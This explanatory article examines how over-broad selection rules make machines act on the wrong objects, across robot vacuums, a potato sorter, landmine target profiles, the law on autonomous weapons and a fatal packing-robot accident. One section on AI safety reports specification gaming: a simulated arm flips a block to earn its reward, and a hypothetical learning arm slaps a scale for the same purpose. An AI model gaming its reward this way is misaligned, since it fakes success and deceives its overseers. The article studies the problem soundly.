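# Specification errors in automated physical systems: how a category defined too broadly can make a machine act on the wrong objects

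## What it means for a machine's selection rule to be too broad

An automated machine needs some way to pick out the objects it should act on. A sorting arm, a crop sprayer and a car's automatic brake all measure something about what is in front of them and act if the measurement meets a set of conditions. Those conditions are the machine's selection rule. A specification error occurs when the rule picks out the wrong objects even though the machine applies it correctly. This differs from a breakdown because the sensor may read accurately and the program may run as written, and the machine still cuts or sprays something that nobody wanted it to touch. Safety engineers have written about such faults in factories, aircraft and cars for decades. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, took up the same problem under other names in the 2010s.

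A household accident in South Korea is a small-scale example of this fault. CBS News reported in *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) that, early that year, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon lay down for a nap on her floor while her robot vacuum cleaner was running, and it began to suck up her hair. She woke in pain, could not switch the machine off, and called the emergency services from the floor. Firefighters freed her, and she lost some hair.

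The reports differ on details. CBS News mentions four firefighters and a photograph dated 3 February, while TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) mentions two paramedics and dates the accident to 3 January. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first called the machine a Roomba, then added a note that iRobot, which makes Roombas, had denied the machine was one of its models.

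The Changwon robot vacuum probably had no step at which it told hair from dust. No report describes its insides, but in *Roomba features, Roomba stops for 3 reasons*, a page from a Roomba manual, iRobot tells owners that the robot will pick up pet hair and dust without sensing them. If the Changwon machine worked in a similar way, it vacuumed up hair lying on a floor, which is what people buy such machines to do, even though this hair was attached to a person. Press reports described this as a mistake. CBS News wrote that the machine "mistook" the hair for filth, and The Irish Times, in *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*, described it as "apparently mistaking it for dust". The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) came closer to the likely explanation, finding no sign that the vacuum was doing anything other than following its programming.

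### From sensor reading to physical action

The owner of a vacuum cleaner wants it to pick up dirt, so dirt is the intended target. The category is everything that satisfies the selection rule, whether or not the designers meant it to. On that floor in Changwon, the category included dust, crumbs and the hair of a sleeping woman. Her hair was a lookalike, which is an object that is not an intended target but satisfies the rule or comes close to it. A lookalike only has to resemble the target in the few properties that the machine responds to, so a person may not see the resemblance.

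Those properties are usually proxies for what the designers care about. No sensor measures dirtiness, for example. The machine responds instead to a measurable feature the designers chose, such as weight, height or speed.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column for Communications of the ACM, describes machines of this kind as a loop. Sensors measure the state of a physical process and send it to a controller. The controller compares that state with its goals and sends a signal to an actuator, such as a motor or valve, which turns the signal into movement. Leveson points out that software harms nobody on its own. Injury usually takes physical energy, which enters the loop only at the actuator.

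Some Roombas detect a dirty patch of floor by a proxy, a count of electric pulses. *Debris sensor for cleaning apparatus* (Cohen, Landry and Ozick, 2018), a patent that iRobot holds, describes a piezoelectric sensor, which gives off a pulse when something strikes it. According to the website Explain that Stuff, bits of dirt hit the sensor, an excessive number of pulses presumably sets off the "dirt detect" mode, and the robot goes back over the patch more slowly. iRobot's manual lists pepper, sand and rice as debris the sensors respond to. The proxy is too narrow because a carpet thick with dog hair does not register, and too broad because a handful of spilled beads presumably would.

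Some selection rules are set by hardware rather than software. The pulse count determines where the robot slows down, but the brushes and suction determine what ends up in the bin, and their rule is in effect "anything loose, light and within reach".

A proxy can also fail without warning. The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?*, a casebook of industrial accidents, describes a plant that drew on a water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made another supply available. One day someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The instrument was working correctly, but it detected only low pressure, and its designers had wanted to know whether there was any water.

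### Wrong rule, misread object, missing class

When a machine acts on the wrong object, news reports tend to say that "the robot mistook one thing for another", a phrase that covers three different faults. In a specification error, the machine measures the object correctly, but its rule includes objects it should exclude. In a recognition error, the rule is sound but the machine misreads the object, as when a sorter for green glass removes a brown bottle because the lamp above it is failing. In the third kind of fault, the machine has no class for the object. For example, a waste sorter with classes only for cardboard, glass and tin will either assign a car battery to the nearest class or not respond to it.

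Carmakers have standard terms for part of this problem. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise the shortcomings it covers as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both from an automated driving system. An incomplete rule for following distance, which lets the car drive too close to the one ahead, is an insufficiency of specification, while a front radar with a limited range is an insufficiency of performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives another example of insufficient performance, an object detector that finds too few of the obstacles in the vehicle's path. The 2024 analysis also mentions uncommon freeway signs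 that the system cannot process because they were never part of its specification. It reasonably counts this missing class as a specification problem, but a missing class needs a different repair from a category that is too broad, so this section keeps the two separate.

Recognition errors call for better sensors, more training pictures or a faster computer. None of this helps with a specification error. A sharper sensor only makes the machine more consistent in picking out the wrong object. Somebody has to rewrite the conditions, and before that somebody has to notice that they are wrong, which ordinary testing will not bring out. Testing can show that software agrees with its requirements, Leveson writes, and cannot show whether the requirements are flawed. After an Airbus accident at Warsaw airport in which the braking system failed, the inquiry found no errors in the program at all, according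 to the textbook *Software Engineering*, in its section *Safety requirements*. The software had met its specification, and the specification had left out a rare situation. The car standard offers little help with finding such gaps in advance. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes, ISO 21448 has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. (The paper then proposes one.)

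When a machine has no class for a kind of object, someone has to find out that the object exists and then supply examples of it. In August 2016, The Next Web reported in *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* that Jesse Newton's Roomba had started cleaning at 1:30 a.m., run into dog feces in the living room, and spread them through the apartment. iRobot responded five years later with the Roomba j7+. Its staff had spent years building a database of pet droppings to train the new model's camera system, Popular Science explains in *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*, and the chief executive spoke of "many, many thousands" of Play-Doh models.

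The new class did some good. In *iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1*, a comparison by the product-testing site RTINGS, the j7+ avoided 93% of obstacles on bare floor and 58% on carpet, and always avoided pet waste. The i1, which has no object recognition, avoided 0% on both surfaces. The two models also have different sensors, so recognition may not explain the whole difference. Some of the 42% of obstacles that the j7+ failed to avoid on carpet may be things for which it still has no class. The rest are recognition errors, which a machine without object recognition cannot make.

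These distinctions are harder to draw in systems that learn from examples. iRobot didn't need to write a definition of pet waste, because the training pictures served as one. If the pictures left out a common variety, one engineer might call the resulting failure a recognition error and another a specification error, and neither would be obviously wrong. The cause still has to be determined case by case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for AI systems generally, investigators need to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or the interaction between them, and should not automatically blame the system's objective.

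The best-known count of how often specification is to blame is a 1995 analysis of 34 control-system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of the incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. HSE maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings still held. However, the booklet was written to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, so its cases are not a random sample, and "inadequate specification" covers much more than rules that are too broad.

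Leveson goes much further, writing that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. That claim is hard to test, because whenever the program's logic seems to be at fault, she traces it back to a missing requirement. In the same column, she also names a different leading cause of unsafe control actions, a controller with a wrong picture of the world. One of her examples is a recognition error, in which a driver does not see a pedestrian. Her figure is best taken as evidence that coding errors are rare in accidents. It does not show how the remaining accidents divide between bad rules and bad perception.

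### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical packing plant, a belt carries 950 potatoes and 50 stones. The stones are the intended target, and a flap is meant to knock them off the belt. Stones are dense, so the designers use weight as the proxy and have the flap remove anything heavier than 200 grams. A few stones are small, and a fair number of potatoes are large.

| | Heavier than 200 g: flap removes it | 200 g or lighter: flap leaves it |
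|---|---|---|
| Stone (50) | 45 correct removals | 5 false negatives |
| Potato (950) | 95 false positives | 855 correctly left alone |

A false positive is a non-target that the machine treats as a target, here a good potato on the floor. A false negative is an intended target that the machine passes over, here a stone in the bag. The machine handles 90% of the stones and 90% of the potatoes correctly, but 95 of the 140 objects it removes, or 68%, are potatoes. Potatoes outnumber stones by nineteen to one, so the machine removes more potatoes than stones even though it wrongly removes only 10% of the potatoes.

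The obvious response is to tighten the rule by raising the cut-off.

| Flap removes anything heavier than | Stones removed | Potatoes removed (false positives) | Stones left in (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 49 | 285 | 1 |
| 200 g | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| 300 g | 30 | 19 | 20 |
| 400 g | 12 | 2 | 38 |

Saving more potatoes risks letting more stones through. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A packer whose slicing blades shatter on stones will accept 285 wasted potatoes, but one who sells to households that wash and peel by hand probably will not. This tradeoff holds only while the machine sorts by weight. Measuring density would separate stones from potatoes far better and could reduce both kinds of error. Designers can also have a machine abstain, by doing nothing or asking a person, when an object is not clearly a target.

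Suppose a worker reaches across the belt and her hand presses on the scale with the weight of half a kilogram. All four rules would select her hand. Raising the cut-off from 150 to 400 grams reduced the number of potatoes lost from 285 to 2, but it would not protect her. Neither table has a row for hands, because whoever put together the test batch thought only of stones and potatoes. Leveson similarly says that simulation can show only that engineers have handled the things they thought of.

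Whether the rule is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly argues on this basis that a specification is not unsafe merely because it is incomplete. Behind a fence that keeps hands away, the same flap on the same setting damages only potatoes. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but far more dangerous to fire in the mall.

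### Rules for what to ignore

Some machines work from the opposite kind of list and act on everything except what their designers have listed. The j7+ cleans whatever it meets on the floor apart from what it recognises as an obstacle. When a machine must either act on each object or ignore it, shrinking the "ignore" category enlarges the "act on" category. A "do not hit" list that is too narrow is therefore an "act on" rule that is too broad. The error in Newton's Roomba can be described as wrongly including dog mess among the things to clean or as wrongly omitting it from the things to avoid.

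A rule for what a machine should ignore can also be too broad, and then the harm comes from inaction. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The car's tracking system detected both halves, but it tracked the front half and disregarded the back half, which the car then hit. If braking is the action, this was a false negative. It was still the same kind of fault as the one in Changwon, because the category of things to disregard included something that did not belong there.

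Designers can list either the objects a machine should act on or the exceptions it should leave alone. The two kinds of list are logically interchangeable, but in practice a machine will act on an object the designers forgot if they listed the exceptions, and leave it alone if they listed the targets. A list of exceptions also protects only the objects the machine recognises, so a recognition error does damage, whereas with a list of targets the machine would only miss a target.

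Designers also cannot count on finishing such a list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which concerns AI systems in general, argues that a foolproof specification of what is unacceptable could require spelling out an exponentially large number of behaviours. If a situation is described by just twenty yes-or-no features, there are already 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, to divide into allowed and forbidden. The paper concludes that people must accept less than a complete guarantee, as aviation does when it keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. It adds that nobody can yet quantify the risks of AI that precisely.

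### The specification wanted, written and revealed

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini introduced terms for this problem on the safety blog of the AI company DeepMind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits them with distinguishing the ideal specification, which is what the designer intends, from the design specification, which is what the designer implements. A third term, the revealed specification, refers to what the system is observed to do.

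Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate all three with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour in a real kitchen then reveals how well the formula matched what the designer wanted. At the packing plant, the wanted specification was "remove the stones and nothing else", and the written one was "remove anything over 200 grams". The revealed specification was what the machine actually did, which left 45 stones and 95 potatoes on the floor.

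A specification error is a mismatch between what the designers wanted and the rule they wrote. Recognition errors and breakdowns instead make the machine's behaviour differ from the written rule. Goal misgeneralisation, which DeepMind (2022) described, also does this, but only in learning systems. A system trained on a correct specification learns a different goal and pursues it competently.

The problem is older than the vocabulary, which was new in 2018. Within weeks or months, Alexander (2018) remarked in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the discrepancy was not restricted to machine learning "or even to software", and that machine learning merely offers new ways of producing it. The silent water alarm supports his point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specifying and validating the desired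 behaviour among the field's research areas, separately from building a system that meets the specification.

### Broad rules and exploited loopholes

AI researchers most often discuss bad specifications in connection with specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define this in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their main example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. They write that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. Omitting one such condition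 makes the specification "too broad".

The potato sorter has the same flaw, but the flaw leads to harm differently in the two machines. The arm's learning algorithm searched through many possible movements for ones that earned reward, which drew it towards loopholes that did the same. The sorter's flap does no searching, so the flaw causes harm only when the belt brings a large potato.

The two problems get worse under different conditions. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never have found, so a specification can work well for years and then fail when the learner improves. A fixed rule fails when its surroundings change, for instance when the farm starts growing a bigger variety of potato. An engineer has to imagine what a clever system might try in the first case and know what might come down the belt in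 the second.

One machine can have both problems. Suppose an arm that learns by trial and error replaces the flap, and the arm gets a reward each time the scale shows more than 200 grams and then drops back to zero. It will knock off large potatoes, as the flap did. With enough practice, it may also learn to slap the scale, since that produces the same readings.

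## Landmines and other weapons set off by a sensor

A landmine uses one of the simplest selection rules. One common kind explodes when enough weight presses on it, and another when something pulls a wire. Once the mine is laid, nobody operates it. Specialists call such mines victim-activated because the person injured is usually the one who set off the mine.

An army that lays antipersonnel mines usually wants to stop enemy troops, but the mines can also be set off by its own troops, farmers, children, cattle and cars. *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, gives a typical rule for an antipersonnel mine as "weight greater than 10kg". Its illustration for a mine meant for vehicles uses 150 kilograms. The legal definition of an antipersonnel mine doesn't single out soldiers either. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws these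 mines in the countries that join it, covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

### Why no weight setting separates soldiers from civilians

Adult soldiers and adult farmers weigh about the same, so any weight threshold that spared most of the farmers would also spare most of the soldiers. By contrast, a packer who sorts stones from potatoes by weight can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, because stones tend to be heavier. A mine threshold of 40 kilograms would protect small children, most of whom weigh more than 10 kilograms by the age of two, but hardly anyone else. Antivehicle mines spare people on foot, but a loaded bus weighs as much as many military vehicles.

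A more precise weight sensor would not help a landmine distinguish a soldier from a farmer, because the two differ in legal status and conduct, which the sensor cannot measure. Surrendering, for example, changes a soldier's legal status without changing his weight.

*Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) calls landmines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can lay one so that it targets a particular person. The rule that sets off a mine is too broad for its stated purpose, but its users have accepted that. Anyone who lays a mine on a footpath knows that whoever walks there can set it off, so "error" is not quite the right word when a farmer steps on one. The makers of the Changwon vacuum cleaner, by contrast, had probably never thought about a sleeping customer's hair.

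The rule also stays in force after its purpose has gone. Mines can kill decades after a war, when the enemy troops have left and only civilians cross the ground, so every person they hit is then a false positive.

### Counting the casualties

The campaign's yearly count, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10% more than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of them. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. The other 44 presumably have no recorded outcome.

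Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The army there and the militias fighting it both use mines widely. Syria came next with 1,602, a rise of more than half, as civilians returned after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, many of them walking home over ground that had been mined against an army.

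News reports disagree about the share of children because they leave out part of the definition. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts children at half of all those affected. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025* (2026) makes the narrower and more plausible claim that children were half of the civilian casualties whose ages were recorded. If investigators record children's ages more reliably than adults', the true share is lower. The campaign's figure for all years since 1999 is 36%, also among civilians of known age.

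The civilian share was higher in 2024, at 90% of 6,279 casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). If both percentages apply to the full totals, the number of civilian casualties still rose slightly in 2025, from about 5,650 to about 5,820, while other casualties rose much faster.

*Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), by the campaign's research arm, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, says all these totals are minimums because many affected countries underreport. The June figure for Myanmar was 745, taken only from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The total of 1,891 appeared five months later. The researchers also leave out people hit by airstrikes and artillery. A UN database listed 577 casualties for north-east Nigeria, but a third of the incidents behind them were airstrikes or artillery fire.

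The headline total needs correcting before it can be used as evidence about selection rules, because it includes people injured by unexploded shells and bombs. Those weapons failed to go off when they should have, and no rule picked out their victims. Improvised mines set off by their victims killed or injured 1,530 people, about 22% of the total and more than any other type of device.

The 84% figure is also not an error rate like the potato sorter's 68%. Some of the soldiers in the count may have stepped on their own side's mines. A minefield can also serve its purpose without hitting anyone, because armies lay mines to stop an enemy's advance, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) notes. Casualty figures cannot show how often minefields do this.

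Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty still has 162 members. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

### Target profiles

Moyes's paper uses the term "target profile" for the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force based on its own sensor readings, such as the rule that triggers a mine. He contrasts two ways of aiming. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person chooses a place and time at which they believe the target will be. The intelligence may be wrong, but someone has made a judgement about that specific place. With a mine, a missile-defence system or certain guided missiles, a person chooses a type of thing, and the sensor readings determine where and when the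 weapon strikes.

The second method depends on a proxy, and the weapon's sensor limits which proxies it can use. A weapon with only a pressure sensor can detect objects only by the pressure they exert. The table lists proxies that Moyes mentions and some unintended objects that could match them.

| Weapon | Proxy | Intended target | Possible lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mine | Weight of a person | Enemy soldiers | Farmers, children, livestock |
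| Antivehicle mine | Weight of a vehicle | Military vehicles | Buses, lorries, tractors |
| Some anti-armour munitions | Heat shape | Armoured vehicles | Other vehicles with hot engines |
| Some torpedoes | Sound signature | Enemy ships | Ships that sound similar |
| Some missile-defence systems | Radar signature | Incoming missiles | Aircraft with a similar signature |

Moyes illustrates the problem with two overlapping circles, one for the intended targets and one for everything that matches the profile. How well they overlap depends on the weapon. A system that recognises the sound of individual enemy ships may match almost nothing but its intended targets, while an antipersonnel mine matches much else. Missile defence has generally caused less concern, but its profiles can also match the wrong object, as when a Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003.

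One of his examples is a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles but uses a weapon that strikes the heat of any vehicle engine. He points out that if the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Suppose the area holds 5 armoured vehicles and 45 civilian ones, all equally likely to come within range. The chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is one in ten. If 40 of the civilian vehicles leave, the chance rises to one in two, although neither the weapon nor its profile has changed.

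International law already uses this remedy for some mines. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of arms, armies may place these mines only inside a marked, monitored and fenced perimeter that keeps civilians out. The fence limits what can reach the mine without changing the rule that sets it off. But as Moyes notes, the mines keep working after the fence has decayed or the guards have fled.

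Weapons that home on radar signals also rely on a proxy that does not fully match the intended target. An air force uses them to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles, but if the target profile is "any radar transmission", the radars of airports, weather stations and fishing boats fit it too. Designers can add conditions, such as the frequency or pulse pattern of a known military model. A civilian radar with similar characteristics would still fit the profile, and an enemy crew could cause a false negative by switching off its transmitter.

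### Narrowing a profile, and the trouble with exceptions

Moyes acknowledges that a very narrow profile suits few situations and may miss real targets, while a crude one needs tighter control over where and when an army uses it. Diplomats have argued for years about such boundaries for antivehicle mines. Some of these mines have sensitive fuzes, and some have devices that set off the mine when somebody tries to move it. Either feature can bring the profile close to that of an antipersonnel mine, even if the weapon is labeled antivehicle.

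Another proposal keeps the broad profile but adds exceptions, so that the weapon attacks a certain kind of vehicle unless it detects something like an ambulance's emblem. Moyes has good reason to be sceptical. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of exceptions requires civilians to show that they are on it. Ambulances come in many forms, and mud or darkness can hide their markings. He also worries that commanders would rely on the exceptions and use the weapon in places where they would otherwise not have used it. He is less concerned about a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because an aircraft can appear there in only a few ways.

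A commander has to know what fits a weapon's target profile, including things nobody wants to hit, and that knowledge depends on how the weapon was tested. If a weapon that detects engine heat is tested only on armoured vehicles, Moyes warns, commanders should not be told that it targets only armoured vehicles. The packing plant made the same mistake with a test batch that contained stones and potatoes but no hands. Profiles produced by machine learning make this harder because people may be unable to tell which features trigger recognition, and an object that causes a false positive may look nothing like the target to a person.

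His paper proposes bans on profiles that represent people and on profiles that can change while the weapon is in use. With any other profile, users would have to understand it and limit the area and duration of each use.

### What a user can know in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reaches similar conclusions from a legal starting point. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, concerns weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention after someone activates them. It describes mines as "unsophisticated" weapons of this kind. Because the surroundings trigger the strike, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

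The laws of war, however, assign their duties to people. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. The ICRC reasons that if human judgement ends at activation, the commander has to make these assessments beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active. That is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

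The type of target matters because the legal status of some targets can change. A warship is always a military target by its nature, but a house is one only while an army is using it. A fighter who is wounded or surrendering gains protection at once, and a target profile written beforehand cannot account for this. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on target type, duration, scale and area, with no civilians present and a human supervisor able to intervene.

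The ICRC acknowledges that current practice is more restrained than this argument might suggest. Armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC singles out mines as the exception. It worries that militaries are now starting to use autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more places.

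In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, gives a different account of who selects targets. He argues that selection happens in many stages. Military staff start with a pool of candidates and repeatedly narrow it by operational, legal and other criteria. An autonomous weapon is involved near the end, when it compares what its sensors detect with a profile that people have defined. On this view, even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate selection.

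People limit what a sensor-triggered weapon can act on when they choose the target type, place and time. A commander who activates a missile-defence system at sea for an hour has excluded nearly everything except missiles and aircraft. But these choices do not guarantee that only intended targets remain. An army that mines a footpath has also chosen all three, yet anyone who uses the path can set off the mines.

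Sari does not consider the early narrowing sufficient either. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. He argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon is about to strike, so nobody can fully meet it when the weapon is activated. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and picking out the individual target. People and machines can share these tasks in different ways.

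The ICRC and Sari disagree about what follows from the user's ignorance. The ICRC wants the whole assessment done before activation, with restrictions tight enough to make that possible. Sari thinks the duty to verify continues after activation, and he questions the ICRC's position that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. The dispute makes little practical difference for a pressure mine, because nobody can foresee everyone who will cross a field over ten years, and a pressure plate can check only their weight.

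Some states reasonably argue that existing law is sufficient. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2019 that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and they require states to review new weapons before using them. If a weapon's target profile is too broad for use in a town, using it there is arguably already unlawful.

Moyes replies that each state conducts its own reviews and only has to test a weapon against existing rules. No explicit rule covers, for example, a weapon that develops its own profile after activation. The history of mines supports him, because general rules against indiscriminate attacks applied to mines, but states still found they needed specific restrictions and then a ban on antipersonnel mines.

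### The 2026 review conference

After a week of talks at the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW in Geneva, states agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that a group of governmental experts will do this work and make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

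Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the result, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

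Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. It again asked for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. The experts now have until 2028 to agree on what the instrument should say about target types, places and durations, and whether any of it will bind the states that sign.

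## A packing robot and robotic lawn mowers that did not recognise living things

The CCW requires armies to fence off certain minefields because a mine goes off under anyone who steps on it. Factories also use fences to protect people from industrial robots. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a technician was within reach of one of these robots at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, a county in southern South Korea. The robot was used to stack boxes of bell peppers on pallets. Its arm seized the man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. He was in his forties and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. According to Forkliftaction's *South Korean robot kills worker, report* (2023), he had been checking the robot's sensors ahead of a test run.

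In one of the first reports, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, AFP cited a police account that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box". Another, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, said police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box.

By the next day the police account had changed. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local police station, said the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered one but a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A second official, who was unnamed and not authorised to speak to reporters, said security footage showed the man near the robot, holding a box. He said the box had probably triggered the robot and that this was "clearly not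 a case where a robot confused a human with a box". A longer Associated Press report, published by Quartz as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

The original story continued to circulate after the denial. Forkliftaction repeated the claim of a mix-up nine days after the death, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI systems, repeats it in *Incident 599*. The police do not appear to have published a conclusion since, so the cause remains unsettled.

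### A machine with no class for people

The unnamed official was right that the robot did not confuse a person with a box in the ordinary sense of the word. To do that, a machine needs a class for each and has to pick the wrong one. The Goseong robot had sensors for detecting boxes and, as far as anyone has reported, none for detecting people. A machine like that has two possible readings, "box" and "no box", and a better sensor would not have added a third.

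Something other than a box might still have triggered the robot. None of these reports describes the sensor, but many packing lines shine a beam of light across the belt and count anything that interrupts it as a box, including a man's arm. If this robot used such a sensor, the first reports would have been roughly right about what triggered it but wrong to call it a malfunction.

If the official was also right that the man was holding a box, the robot detected what its designers wanted it to detect. Similarly, the hair on the floor in Changwon was real hair lying loose, though still attached to a woman. The fault would then be that the rule did not require people to be out of reach when the arm moved. Defining "box" more carefully would not have added this condition, because it concerns the target's surroundings.

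"Human error" is also a vague explanation, because it does not identify who made the mistake. It may have been the man who carried a box up to a robot that was switched on, the person who left it on, or the person who planned a check that could only be done from that spot. Asia Business Daily reported that the police intended to question the plant's safety managers and look for negligence.

### Keeping people out, and letting an inspector in

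Designers of industrial robots usually leave people out of the robot's rule on purpose and rely on the layout of the workplace to keep them away. A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the arm. If nobody can be inside the fence while the arm is moving, the robot does not have to detect people.

The fence has gaps so that boxes and pallets can get in and out. Engineers often put a light curtain across a gap, which is a row of infrared beams that stops the robot when something breaks one of them. A light curtain has no class for people either. It responds to any opaque object, which is far too broad a category for detecting people, but this does little harm because the only action is to stop the robot, and a false positive interrupts the plant's work for a few seconds.

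A machine that stacks pallets has to send every finished pallet out through the curtain, which would normally stop the robot. Engineers therefore add sensors that detect the pallet and switch the curtain off while it passes, which they call muting. The muting sensors need their own rule for what to ignore. If that rule is too broad, a person who walks in beside a pallet, or who blocks the sensors in the same order as a pallet would, can reach the robot without stopping it.

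The usual precaution during repairs and cleaning is lock-out. Before going in, a worker switches off the power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key, so that nobody else can restart the machine. This prevents accidents like one that Asia Business Daily describes. In Jangseong, in the June before the Goseong death, a woman was cleaning a factory robot when a colleague started it by accident, and the arm struck and killed her.

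Lock-out works less well for the job the technician in Goseong was doing, because checking how a robot responds to its sensors requires the power to be on. Industrial robots have a mode for such work in which the arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the person inside the robot's work area holds a switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or clenching it in fright stops the arm. But the inspector has to select this mode, and can't hold the switch while carrying a box in both hands. Neither CBS News nor Quartz reported which mode the Goseong robot was in or whether it had a fence.

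A more recent death in Japan also involved a check on running equipment. *死亡災害発生状況* (2026), a list of fatal accidents from the Shizuoka Labour Bureau (静岡労働局), records that in June 2025 a temporary worker operating a welding line leaned in to check the equipment. A robot that moves parts crushed the worker against the frame that holds the parts for welding. The worker never left hospital and died on 7 January 2026. Quartz mentions that in March 2023 a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan, South Korea, seriously injured a worker who was examining it.

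These cases happened to reach the news or an official list, so they cannot show what share of robot accidents happen during inspections. The Korean accident statistics that Asia Business Daily cites do not show this either, because the newspaper breaks them down only by industry and type of injury. Industrial robots injured 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, 29 of them fatally. The machine caught or pinched the person in 187 cases and hit them in 121.

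### Driving mowers into dead hedgehogs

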